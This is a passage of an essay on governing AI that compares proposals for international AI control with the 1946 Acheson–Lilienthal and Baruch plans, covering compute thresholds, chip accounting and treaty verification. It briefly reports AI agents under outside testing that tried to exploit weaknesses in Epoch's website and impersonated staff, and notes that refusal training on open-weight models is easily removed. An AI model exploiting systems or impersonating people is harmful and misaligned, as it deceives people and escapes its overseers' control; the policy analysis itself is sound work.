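Kurzweil (2000) took a milder position in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that these technologies were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. This argument is much stronger against Joy than against the Acheson–Lilienthal report, because the report would have let countries keep the benefits of atomic energy.

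Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of a field goes on. In his Extropy Institute essay, More thought this could reduce the risk of accidents among those willing to take part. His example was Drexler's advice to design molecular machines that stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature.

This approach is much closer to the thinking of 1946 than Joy's proposal was. Lilienthal's board had also divided a technology into dangerous and safe parts, and denaturing, like Drexler's rare ingredient, was meant to make a useful product hard to misuse. A capable engineer might find a way around either safeguard. The board had planned for this by keeping the dangerous work in the Authority's hands. Drexler's safeguard would protect against accidents by careful developers, but More admitted that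 malicious or less cautious ones would ignore it.

John Seely Brown, the former director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the researcher Paul Duguid paid the most attention to the atomic age. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they argued that Joy, like the optimists he criticised, had predicted the future from the technology alone and left out the ways in which society slows and redirects it. They recalled that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. Protest, regulation, cost and unforeseen technical problems had kept the number to about 100. They saw the same happening to genetically modified crops, which European regulators and Indian protesters were then resisting.

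They also compared Joy with Oppenheimer. Scientists had developed the bomb in secret, so the public first learned of it from the destruction of Hiroshima, and Oppenheimer did not need to raise the alarm. Computers had spread gradually and with good publicity, so Joy had to shout to be heard, which helps to explain his tone. Joy's own comparison also left out that governments in 1946 already agreed that atomic weapons were a danger and argued about the remedy, whereas he first had to persuade people that the danger was real.

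Brown and Duguid treated the atomic age as a precedent for inventing new institutions, and called for similar inventiveness in response to Joy's fears. Their examples included the US Atomic Energy Commission and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in August 1946, while Baruch was still negotiating at the United Nations, and Lilienthal became its first chairman. It is an awkward example because, although it regulated civilian atomic energy from the 1950s, it also built the American nuclear arsenal. A national agency of this kind could make reactors safer without slowing the arms race.

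Brown and Duguid did not mention the Acheson–Lilienthal report or the Baruch Plan, which are the obvious test of their argument. In 1946 officials and scientists responded to a new technology by designing a new kind of institution, but rival governments could not agree to set it up. The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are better evidence for their argument, though both came after the superpowers had built large arsenals.

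Brown and Duguid were also a little unfair to Joy when they described his remedy as principled individuals refusing to work on dangerous technologies, because he had called for international verification as well. They hoped that Joy's warning would prompt society to act and so prove him wrong, as they thought often happened to thoughtful commentators such as Oppenheimer. This was only half true of Oppenheimer, since there has been no nuclear war since 1945 but the arms race that he and other scientists had warned of took place.

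## What AI governance writers take from 1946

Writers on AI governance have examined the plans of 1946 more closely than Joy or his critics did. Some treat the plans as proof that a radical proposal can become official policy, and others as a warning about how such proposals fail. A smaller group wants to copy part of the design.

### How a radical proposal became official policy

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 study at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford to learn how people in power behave when a dangerous new technology appears. They covered the years 1943 to 1951 and worked mainly from published histories, especially Herken's. They had much better material on Washington than on Moscow.

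AI governance writers conclude that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that international politics is in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946. Nobody at the time made a comparable proposal for any other kind of weapon, and even the United Nations Charter did not intrude on national territory as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would have. Yet within three months of the report's completion, Baruch was presenting most of it to the UNAEC as American policy.

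Zaidi and Dafoe explain this partly by fear of the bomb and partly by the war, which had persuaded many people that ordinary politics had failed. The United States also had the power to create new institutions and was already doing so. Atomic scientists campaigned for the report, and the press and government listened to them because they had become famous.

Some supporters of international control did not have high hopes for it. Zaidi and Dafoe call them "realists", people who think about foreign policy in terms of power and national interest. Some of these realists backed control because it was popular, and calculated that talks alone would satisfy the public. If the talks failed, they could blame the Soviet Union. Byrnes also had a bureaucratic motive, since appointing Acheson's committee helped keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that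 campaigners look for officials close to retirement. Stimson made his case to the Cabinet on his last day in office, when he could hope for a legacy at little personal risk.

The 1946 precedent is good evidence that a government will propose giving up a dangerous technology, but weaker evidence that it will follow through, because anyone who expected Moscow to refuse could support the offer with little risk of having to carry it out.

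AI may also lack the conditions that helped in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the world had seen two cities destroyed before the negotiations began, whereas AI may cause no such visible harm in advance. Its accident risks are harder to explain and can sound far-fetched. They thought AI had one advantage, because the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than Truman's and Stalin's governments had, and their interests were less opposed.

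### A review of 43 studies

Zaidi and Dafoe's paper belongs to a small but growing literature, which Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for work in English, and kept 43 studies that drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early development of a technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The plans of 1946 appear mainly in studies of early development. More recent work often looks instead at the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control agreements, and Hatz suggests that this shift reflects how fast AI has developed.

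Many critics say that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them identify policies that will not work for AI, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

Her selection of works favours this conclusion. She left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough detail, and those that made no recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is useless are less likely to have written the kind of study she included. Her defence is also hard to disprove, because she holds that researchers learn something whether or not the two technologies turn out to be alike. That is a good reason to study 1946, but it does not establish how far to rely on it.

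Hatz also makes the early proposals sound more alike than they were. She writes that Bohr's appeals, the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan all involved an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but Bohr's 1944 memorandum proposed no such body.

### Warnings from the failure

According to Hatz, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. A country that proposes AI rules that lock in its own lead should therefore not expect its rivals to find them fair. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect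 no similar agreement on AI until the major powers have a shared idea of what "AI stability" would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

The advice to avoid unfair terms is sound, but Stalin would probably have refused fair terms too, so a country could follow it and still fail to get an agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also complicates the lesson. It locked in the nuclear lead of five countries, yet most of the world joined it. Many governments will evidently accept unequal terms if they get something in return, such as help with peaceful atomic energy, and if they are not about to catch up anyway. The warning about locking in a leader's advantage applies most strongly to the leader's main rival, which in AI is China.

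Many of these studies discuss secrecy, but the writers worry about different things. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that it harms decisions. Groves, for example, could win arguments by telling opponents they did not know what he knew, and he used his control of information to gain influence over policy far beyond his original job of building plants.

Groves's judgement about secrets was erratic. In August 1945 he supported releasing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, because he believed it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves cut a reference to an unforeseen fault in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the cut.

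Toby Ord's 2022 study is about the failure to keep secrets. Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, so Ord expects that a leading AI project's main ideas would leak and rival teams would be close behind. He therefore rejects the idea that the project could leave its safety research until just before it succeeds. Katja Grace (2015) studied Szilard's attempts to keep fission research out of the journals before the bomb existed, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

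Together, these findings suggest that an AI company or government that copied the Manhattan Project's secrecy could expect more harm than good from it, because debate at home would be less informed and its best-resourced rivals would be delayed only briefly.

Zaidi and Dafoe also describe policymaking as a muddle. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and that the difficulty lay in industry, skill and money. Congress was debating who should run atomic energy at home while officials were designing international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this overlap made international control more partisan. American scientists put far more effort into winning civilian control at home than into examining their government's international plans. Something similar could easily happen with AI,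 because the same few experts advise on national laws and on treaties.

Negotiating also carries risks. While negotiations lasted, the United States could not use the bomb as freely to pressure Moscow, and officials risked revealing how few bombs they had. Byrnes offended the British and the French by dealing directly with the Soviets in December 1945. A government ahead in AI would have similar worries, especially if its lead were smaller than others believed.

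### Proposals that borrow the design

Almost no one proposes applying the full 1946 design to AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager come close in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Hatz, they revive the Acheson committee's idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need solutions on that scale, though they accept that such control would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

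They also propose a more modest scheme, which they call "NPT+". It would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set norms for its use and share its benefits. This gives up the international monopoly at the centre of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, but it may need less intrusive monitoring.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI launched in December 2024. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), published the next month, its convenor, Rufo Guerreschi, calls for a new global federal organisation to manage the gravest risks of AI and share its benefits. He says more about how to write the treaty than about what the organisation would do. He wants a convention with a fixed deadline, modelled on the one that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787, with extra weight for powerful states.

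The extra voting weight would partly address the Soviet complaint of 1946, when Moscow expected to lose every vote. But unless that weight amounted to a veto, the United States or China could still lose a vote and walk out. The example of 1787 is not encouraging either, because the American states had fought a war together and already belonged to a confederation, whereas the United States and China are rivals.

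Guerreschi opposes leaving the treaty to those two governments, partly because outsiders could not judge its progress until it was finished and partly because other countries would refuse strict rules they had not helped to write. Stimson and Oppenheimer held nearly the opposite view and preferred to approach Soviet leaders directly. The history supports them more on how to start negotiations, because Baruch and Gromyko committed themselves in public speeches within a week of each other and neither found it easy to change position afterwards. Guerreschi has a better case about the later stages, when an agreement would need many more countries.

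*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, presents the Baruch Plan as the alternative to decades of close calls with nuclear war. It also praises the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missiles and checked compliance mainly with satellites and other means that did not require entering each other's territory. For AI, it suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared code and outside audits. Governments could then create an international organisation to limit the spread of dangerous systems and fund safe ones.

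The Baruch Plan would have ended national control of the dangerous plants, while SALT left each side in possession of its weapons. SALT's main attraction was that each side could check compliance by satellite, without the other's permission. The AI measures lack this advantage because they rely on auditors, who have to be let in.

The table compares the Baruch Plan with what Guerreschi and ControlAI proposed in these two texts.

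| Part of the Baruch Plan | Guerreschi, January 2025 | ControlAI, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| An authority owns or manages the dangerous plants | A federal organisation, but no mention of owning laboratories or computers | An organisation that funds and promotes safe AI, but no mention of ownership |
| Only the authority may do dangerous work | Strict bans and oversight | Limits on the spread of dangerous systems |
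| Punishment without a veto | No penalties named, but powerful states have more say in writing the treaty | Describes Baruch's clause without adopting it |
| Control comes before disarmament | No order of steps beyond the convention itself | Standards and audits first, deeper commitments later |

Guerreschi and ControlAI both adopt the ambition of 1946 but leave out the reasoning behind it. Lilienthal's board argued that inspectors would fail unless their own organisation did the dangerous work. Audits and oversight are forms of inspection, so anyone who relies on them needs an answer to the board's argument. They could argue that the board was wrong, or that AI is easier to inspect than a uranium plant, but neither Guerreschi nor ControlAI does so.

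ControlAI also underestimates what states would have had to give up. It calls the loss of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic", but admitting foreign surveyors or giving up the bomb would have been a substantial concession. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is more realistic about Moscow's objections, listing the loss of the veto and of the chance to build a Soviet bomb.

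### Proposals modelled on the IAEA

Far more people want an "IAEA for AI". Hatz cites a 2023 blog post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, as a proposal for an oversight body like the IAEA. Researchers who favour the model want such a body to set safety standards, promote safe uses, do technical research and check compliance, while companies and governments would keep their laboratories.

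An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would require much less of governments than the plans of 1946, but it would also have less power, since the IAEA depends on the Security Council for serious enforcement. Most of the studies that Hatz reviews stress the model's limits. Software would be harder to track than uranium, the technology might change faster than the agency could, and private companies do much of the work. Several researchers would rather combine parts of different institutions, including the civil aviation agency, the climate science panel and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Others expect overlapping bodies to develop without a single design.

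Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) borrows from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Participating countries would regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The supply restriction is stricter than anything in Atoms for Peace, and it depends on whether computer chips can serve as a choke point. The proposal also has no equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority, so a group of advanced countries would hold the technology and set the conditions for everyone else. Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained about this kind of arrangement.

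The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich offers some support for these weaker models. In RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, she argues that governments built the nuclear system from the measures they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. She also rejects the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most nuclear crises have been disputes about where that line lies. The board's mistake about plutonium and power reactors fits her point.

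But the measures that states will accept may not be enough if a single violation could do great damage. An inspection system that catches most cheats greatly reduces the harm from many small violations, but it offers little protection when one missed violation could be catastrophic.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, an earlier RAND study, Vermeer (2024) proposes different models for different kinds of AI. He thinks a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that can be monitored. He would look to the rules for genetic engineering if dangerous AI were easy to obtain, and to the rules for the internet if AI posed minimal risks. This division is useful, but a system can move from one group to another as costs fall, leaving governments with the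 wrong institution.

Others reject the nuclear model altogether. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the spread of AI is much harder to limit because tens of companies and countries are developing it. The article recommends that governments concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour and study earlier efforts on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. Biological weapons are an awkward example because the Soviet Union secretly violated the 1972 convention.

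Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, add an argument about military value. They wrote after Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for an international institution to govern AI. They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old, crude bomb changes its position in the world, while each improvement in AI adds some advantage but no single step matters as much.

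If they are right, a limited agreement on AI might be easier to reach than the ban of 1946, because hiding a slightly better AI system would bring only a slight gain, unlike hiding a few bombs. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, whereas a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack. The leader in AI would therefore always have a reason to continue. If a future system gave its owner a decisive advantage, a hidden project would also be as serious as a hidden bomb.

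### Sovereignty and concentrated power

All these proposals would require governments to let outsiders limit what they do at home. ControlAI accepts that countries resist this even when it is in humanity's interest, and hopes to reduce the resistance through small steps that build trust. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the danger may be large enough to justify the loss of sovereignty. Supporters of international control made the same argument in 1946, and it convinced many people for about a year.

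AI adds a complication, because companies own most of what an authority would have to control. In 1946 the American government owned Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have transferred them by treaty. Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that AI is moving economic and increasingly political power from governments to companies. He cites figures showing that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models of 2022. A government that wanted to hand over its country's leading AI laboratories would first have to take them from their owners or bind the owners by law.

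An authority strong enough to control AI would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. The 1946 board planned for a nation seizing the Authority's plants but said little about what would happen if the Authority itself abused its position. This omission was tolerable because the plants would have stood on the territory of states with armies. An authority that held the world's only advanced AI might be harder to restrain, especially if the AI brought military power.

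Guerreschi replies that AI is itself already concentrating power and wealth on an immense scale, and that an accountable global body would be better than what is coming. His argument works only if the body is accountable, and most countries have had little practice in supervising such a body. A United Nations advisory group, which Chesterman cites, found that seven rich countries had joined all of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred had joined none.

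### Why a leader would stop

The country that leads in a technology has the most to give up under international control. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, describes how the United States committed itself in 2025 to winning an AI race. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that February, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". In May the government withdrew the previous administration's rule on the spread of AI technology, saying it would have stifled innovation. In July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a global plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation.

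Chesterman finds that governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws of their own for fear of losing a competitive advantage. A leading country would give up far more by accepting an international authority than by passing a national safety law.

Guerreschi answers by offering the United States, China and other powerful states a larger share of AI's benefits and more influence over the treaty. He also tells their presidents that success would make them the greatest statesmen in history. But the RAND study's warning applies to this offer, because terms good enough to persuade the leading state to stop may look to other states like a way of preserving its lead. Baruch had the same difficulty, since he needed a plan that both the Senate and Stalin would accept.

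A harsher answer is to make racing dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, according to Hatz. It suggests that rivals could deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, because each could attack the other's essential AI infrastructure. This "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would create something like the shared vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues think made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

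This kind of deterrence also recalls the 1940s proposals for preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even violent solutions can gain support. During the American monopoly, several generals and well-known journalists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if American leaders had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its plants were. Deterrence of this kind requires rivals to watch each other's AI projects closely, which would remove the overconfidence and ignorance that helped to keep the peace in the 1940s.

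By 2026 people in the AI industry were discussing the speed of development itself. A letter that July was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". A leader would give up less by slowing down than under Baruch's plan, because it would keep its laboratories and could speed up again if others cheated. In that respect a slowdown is closer to the matched halt that Stimson suggested in 1945. Like that proposal, it would leave unsolved how each side could know that the other had slowed down.

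Also in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, with a further exchange due by November. This is the direct contact between rivals that Stimson wanted and Truman never seriously tried. Neither government has to give anything up to talk, so they can begin without settling who would admit inspectors first, but any agreement limiting what they build would have to settle that question.

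## Whether AI has an input that can be controlled as uranium can

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on three technical conditions: a scarce input that inspectors could trace, a usable distinction between dangerous and safe work, and a delay between breaking the agreement and having a weapon. A similar scheme for AI would need an equivalent of each.

### Chips and data centres as the choke point

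Joy thought the technologies he feared had no equivalent of uranium, because ideas do not have to be mined. AI is a partial exception. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and often keeps specialised chips running for months. Data and algorithms are also needed but are harder to track, so most proposals for controlling AI's inputs focus on advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that all computation takes up space and uses energy, in reply to people who think AI is too intangible to govern. They add that American export controls on chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment.

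Very few companies can make these chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium sources and nuclear facilities are much more scattered. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, with five large cloud companies holding more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An agency for chips could start at a few factories, whereas the Authority's geologists would have had to search whole countries for ore.

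It would need the consent of the governments that host those factories, and it might not keep its monopoly for long. The United States restricts exports of high-end chips to more than a dozen countries, and Chinese companies are making their own. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's Ascend chips. A late-2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Publications* puts its computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is well behind, but the Soviet Union built a bomb despite the near-monopoly of uranium that Groves claimed.

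Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre programme, should exceed 9 gigawatts of power capacity across seven sites by 2029, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Sites this large need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and they give off heat. Baker describes how analysts look for secret enrichment plants by their size, security and heat, sometimes by finding roofs where snow does not settle. The same methods should work on large data centres.

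Satellite images can help find a data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), therefore treats them as a supplement. It proposes keeping accounts of chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses. It also warns that a government might spread its chips across many ordinary buildings and link them by network. Training across distant sites is usually slower, but a government trying to avoid inspectors might accept the delay.

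The bigger difference from uranium is that anyone who has a trained model can copy it. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and running one copy takes far less compute than training did. Controlling chips can therefore stop a government from making a model but does much less to stop it from using one that somebody else has made.

### How quickly a compute limit would have to fall

Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and better designs have reduced the amount needed only severalfold. By contrast, the compute needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls every year as researchers find better algorithms and data.

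Suppose a treaty bars any training run above 1e26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since withdrawn. Suppose also that models with some dangerous ability currently take that much compute to train. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years the limit that bars the same ability is

1e26 / *r*^*t*.

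With a threefold fall each year, the limit after three years is 1e26 / 27, or about 3.7e24. With a sixfold fall, it is 1e26 / 216, or about 4.6e23. The table adds other rates and converts each limit into the number of chips needed for a 90-day run, if each chip performs 4e14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after three years | Chips for a 90-day run at the limit |
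|---|---|---|
| None | 1e26 | About 32,000 |
| Twofold | 1.25e25 | About 4,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7e24 | About 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 4.6e23 | About 150 |
| Tenfold | 1e23 | About 32 |
| Fiftyfold | 8e20 | Less than one |

The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The sixfold rate is the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), though its results for different families of models ranged from twofold to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". One method gave an absurd rate of 5 to the power of 12 per year, because GPT-5 used about a fifth of the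 compute to match a rival model released a month earlier, and the method compounded that fivefold gain over twelve months. MIRI, which favours an international halt to advanced AI, gives a high estimate in the title of its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

Across Ho's range, the same dangerous ability might require anywhere from 4,000 chips to a single chip in three years. Negotiators could not responsibly write a schedule of limits into a treaty with that much uncertainty. They would have to let an agency test new methods and lower the limit as it learned, much as the Authority was supposed to keep re-examining its line between dangerous and safe activities.

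There is reason to expect the lower rates for small, secret projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison Ho cites, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this holds more widely, a project with a few hundred chips would not get the full benefit of methods that work best on tens of thousands. However, the experiments were very small, so the conclusions about large models rest on extrapolation.

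Developers can also produce models with less compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. A treaty that stopped anyone from training larger models would also stop the supply of better teachers, but the existing ones would remain.

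Lower limits would also require much more accurate accounting of chips. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of that quarter's shipments, the missing chips could carry out about 17 runs at the threefold limit in the table. Chip accounting that began now would also have to cover large existing stocks, as atomic accounting would have had to by 1953.

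Baker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by covering only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they intend this threshold to rise with the most advanced systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a limit that tracks the leading developers rises at that rate, and a limit that bars a fixed ability falls threefold a year, the two would be more than 3,000 times apart after three years. Inspectors could then monitor every leading laboratory and still miss someone else training a model of a kind that had seemed too dangerous three years earlier.

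*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if these efficiency gains continued, for example if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could try to slow the gains by restricting research on algorithms, but they would then be policing ideas, as Joy proposed, without a scarce material they could control.

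### Whether any model is safe to release

Limiting computing operations only roughly limits danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute thresholds because a better rule, such as requiring international approval of a documented argument that a system is safe, is hard to specify while AI safety is poorly understood. Lilienthal's board had an easier task because it could use physics to judge whether a plant produced bomb material, though it sometimes got the answer wrong.

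The nearest equivalent to denatured fuel is a model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests and tested before release. But removing the refusals takes only a little further training rather than a large separation plant, and researchers have done it repeatedly on models with published weights. A released model therefore resembles the board's denatured plutonium more than its denatured uranium, because a competent engineer can get around a safeguard that looks solid.

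Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work better, since the model would then lack the knowledge as well as the willingness to use it. Baker and colleagues say a treaty could include limits on weapons data. They add that small models, which their methods might miss, may often be enough for narrow military uses. Anyone who obtained the weights could also try to train the model on the missing data later.

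A developer can instead keep the weights and sell access over the internet, much as the Authority would have leased fuel that it still owned. The developer can then refuse customers or cut them off. This is the more promising way to separate safe uses from dangerous ones, but the developer has to monitor what customers do. Governments would also want their own copy for military planning, because few would run it on a system that a foreign body could read or switch off.

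Chesterman says that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. He is right about the expense, but a finished bomb is fairly easy to hide, which is why the board concentrated on mines and plants. With a general-purpose AI model, there may be no separate weapons plant to look for. A model that finds faults in a bank's software for engineers to repair can find the same faults for an attacker without being modified. An international authority that took over every AI system with serious military uses would also run much of the commercial industry, which is close to the complete monopoly that the board had rejected.

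### How much warning a seizure or theft would give

If several governments shared a data centre and the host sent in troops, the others would know at once, as they would have under the 1946 plan. But if the data centre held a finished model, the host could start using it the same day. Training a new one would take months, as it usually does for leading developers. In either case, the host might have a working system well before the board's year was up.

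Chip designers might be able to restore some of the delay by building chips that run only with permission from several governments, or that keep weights encrypted so that only approved chips can read them. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have had nothing comparable, because whoever holds uranium can use it. Baker and colleagues discuss both ideas, but nobody has yet shown that such locks could withstand a government that had the chips in its own laboratory.

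Copying a model's weights, unlike stealing uranium, leaves no gap in the accounts, because the owner still has the original. The first sign of the theft might be the model's use. Other governments could not recover every copy, but they could try to limit the number of chips available to run it.

Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. OpenAI previewed o1, a closed model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to matching it. Ho thinks general gains in efficiency make this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation. R1 is only one case, but publishing its weights made it available to every other government too.

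Rivals with less compute may take longer. A developer with 7 per cent of the leader's compute, the ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2, would need a fourteenfold gain in efficiency to match the leader's present model. That would take nearly two and a half years if efficiency rose threefold a year, a year and a half at sixfold and about 14 months at tenfold. The calculation is crude, because it ignores the possibility that a government could pool several sites and assumes that the follower learns of every improvement. Still, it suggests that a lead in chips gives a delay similar to the one the board wanted, as long as nobody steals the weights or publishes an equivalent model.

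### The differences between AI and atomic energy since 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven ways in which AI and early atomic technology differ. The table sets later evidence beside each.

| Subject | Their comparison in 2021 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled early atomic work | Five companies own most of the world's AI compute |
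| Secrecy | AI research is more public and international | Developers often do not disclose how much compute they used |
| Economic use and spread | AI is already in wide use and easier to enter | Leading systems now cost billions, but copying and catching up are cheaper |
| Seeing the risk | The danger of a bomb is obvious, and AI accidents can sound fantastic | AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch's website in October 2026 |
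| Managing accidents | Bombs and reactors do not adapt or reason | During the same tests, agents also impersonated staff |
| Verification | Atomic tests and supplies are easier to monitor | Researchers have designed methods for AI, but many remain unbuilt |
| Strategic value | More bombs eventually add little, with no clear equivalent for AI | Developers keep increasing the compute they use |

The difference in secrecy between AI and nuclear technology has narrowed most. Zaidi and Dafoe could describe AI as a largely open field, but Ho complains that researchers often do not know the training compute of important models. An agency would have to obtain figures that companies now keep secret. The October incidents, which happened while an outside firm was testing how AI agents behave, make the risk somewhat easier to see, but they exposed no private data and are hardly comparable to Hiroshima.

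Private ownership matters more because so much money depends on it. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946. Epoch estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies that have committed this much money will resist a cap on training, and they have political influence. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists dissuaded the US Congress from regulation by arguing that strict rules would let China take the lead.

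The same commercial interest could sometimes favour inspection. Export controls cost American chip companies sales. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could show how a buyer used its chips, the United States might be able to sell to countries it now excludes.

### What inspectors could check

Baker's 2023 study, which he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, is the most detailed comparison with nuclear inspection. He found no known major failures in the strongest systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, for limiting the superpowers' arsenals, or for detecting nuclear tests. The weaker system that the IAEA used before the Additional Protocol missed secret plants in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Its negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find such plants and that most countries could not build a complete set of them.

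Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of inspecting AI could be reduced to ones that governments have managed before. Governments would first have to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing private data, and set up a limited inspection system early, whose powers they could extend quickly. The argument is encouraging, but governments managed these difficulties in separate treaties, and managing them all in one would be harder. The good record of those treaties is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Baker acknowledges, neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the most serious kind of cheating. His argument covers only training that needs very large numbers of chips, and he wrote before the highest estimates of efficiency gains appeared.

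Two years later, Baker and colleagues divided the job into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that those models had the required properties, that known data centres were doing nothing else, and that no large collection of chips was hidden. A cheat would choose whichever check was weakest. The paper proposes six largely independent methods of catching one:

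- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure electricity use and similar signals;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

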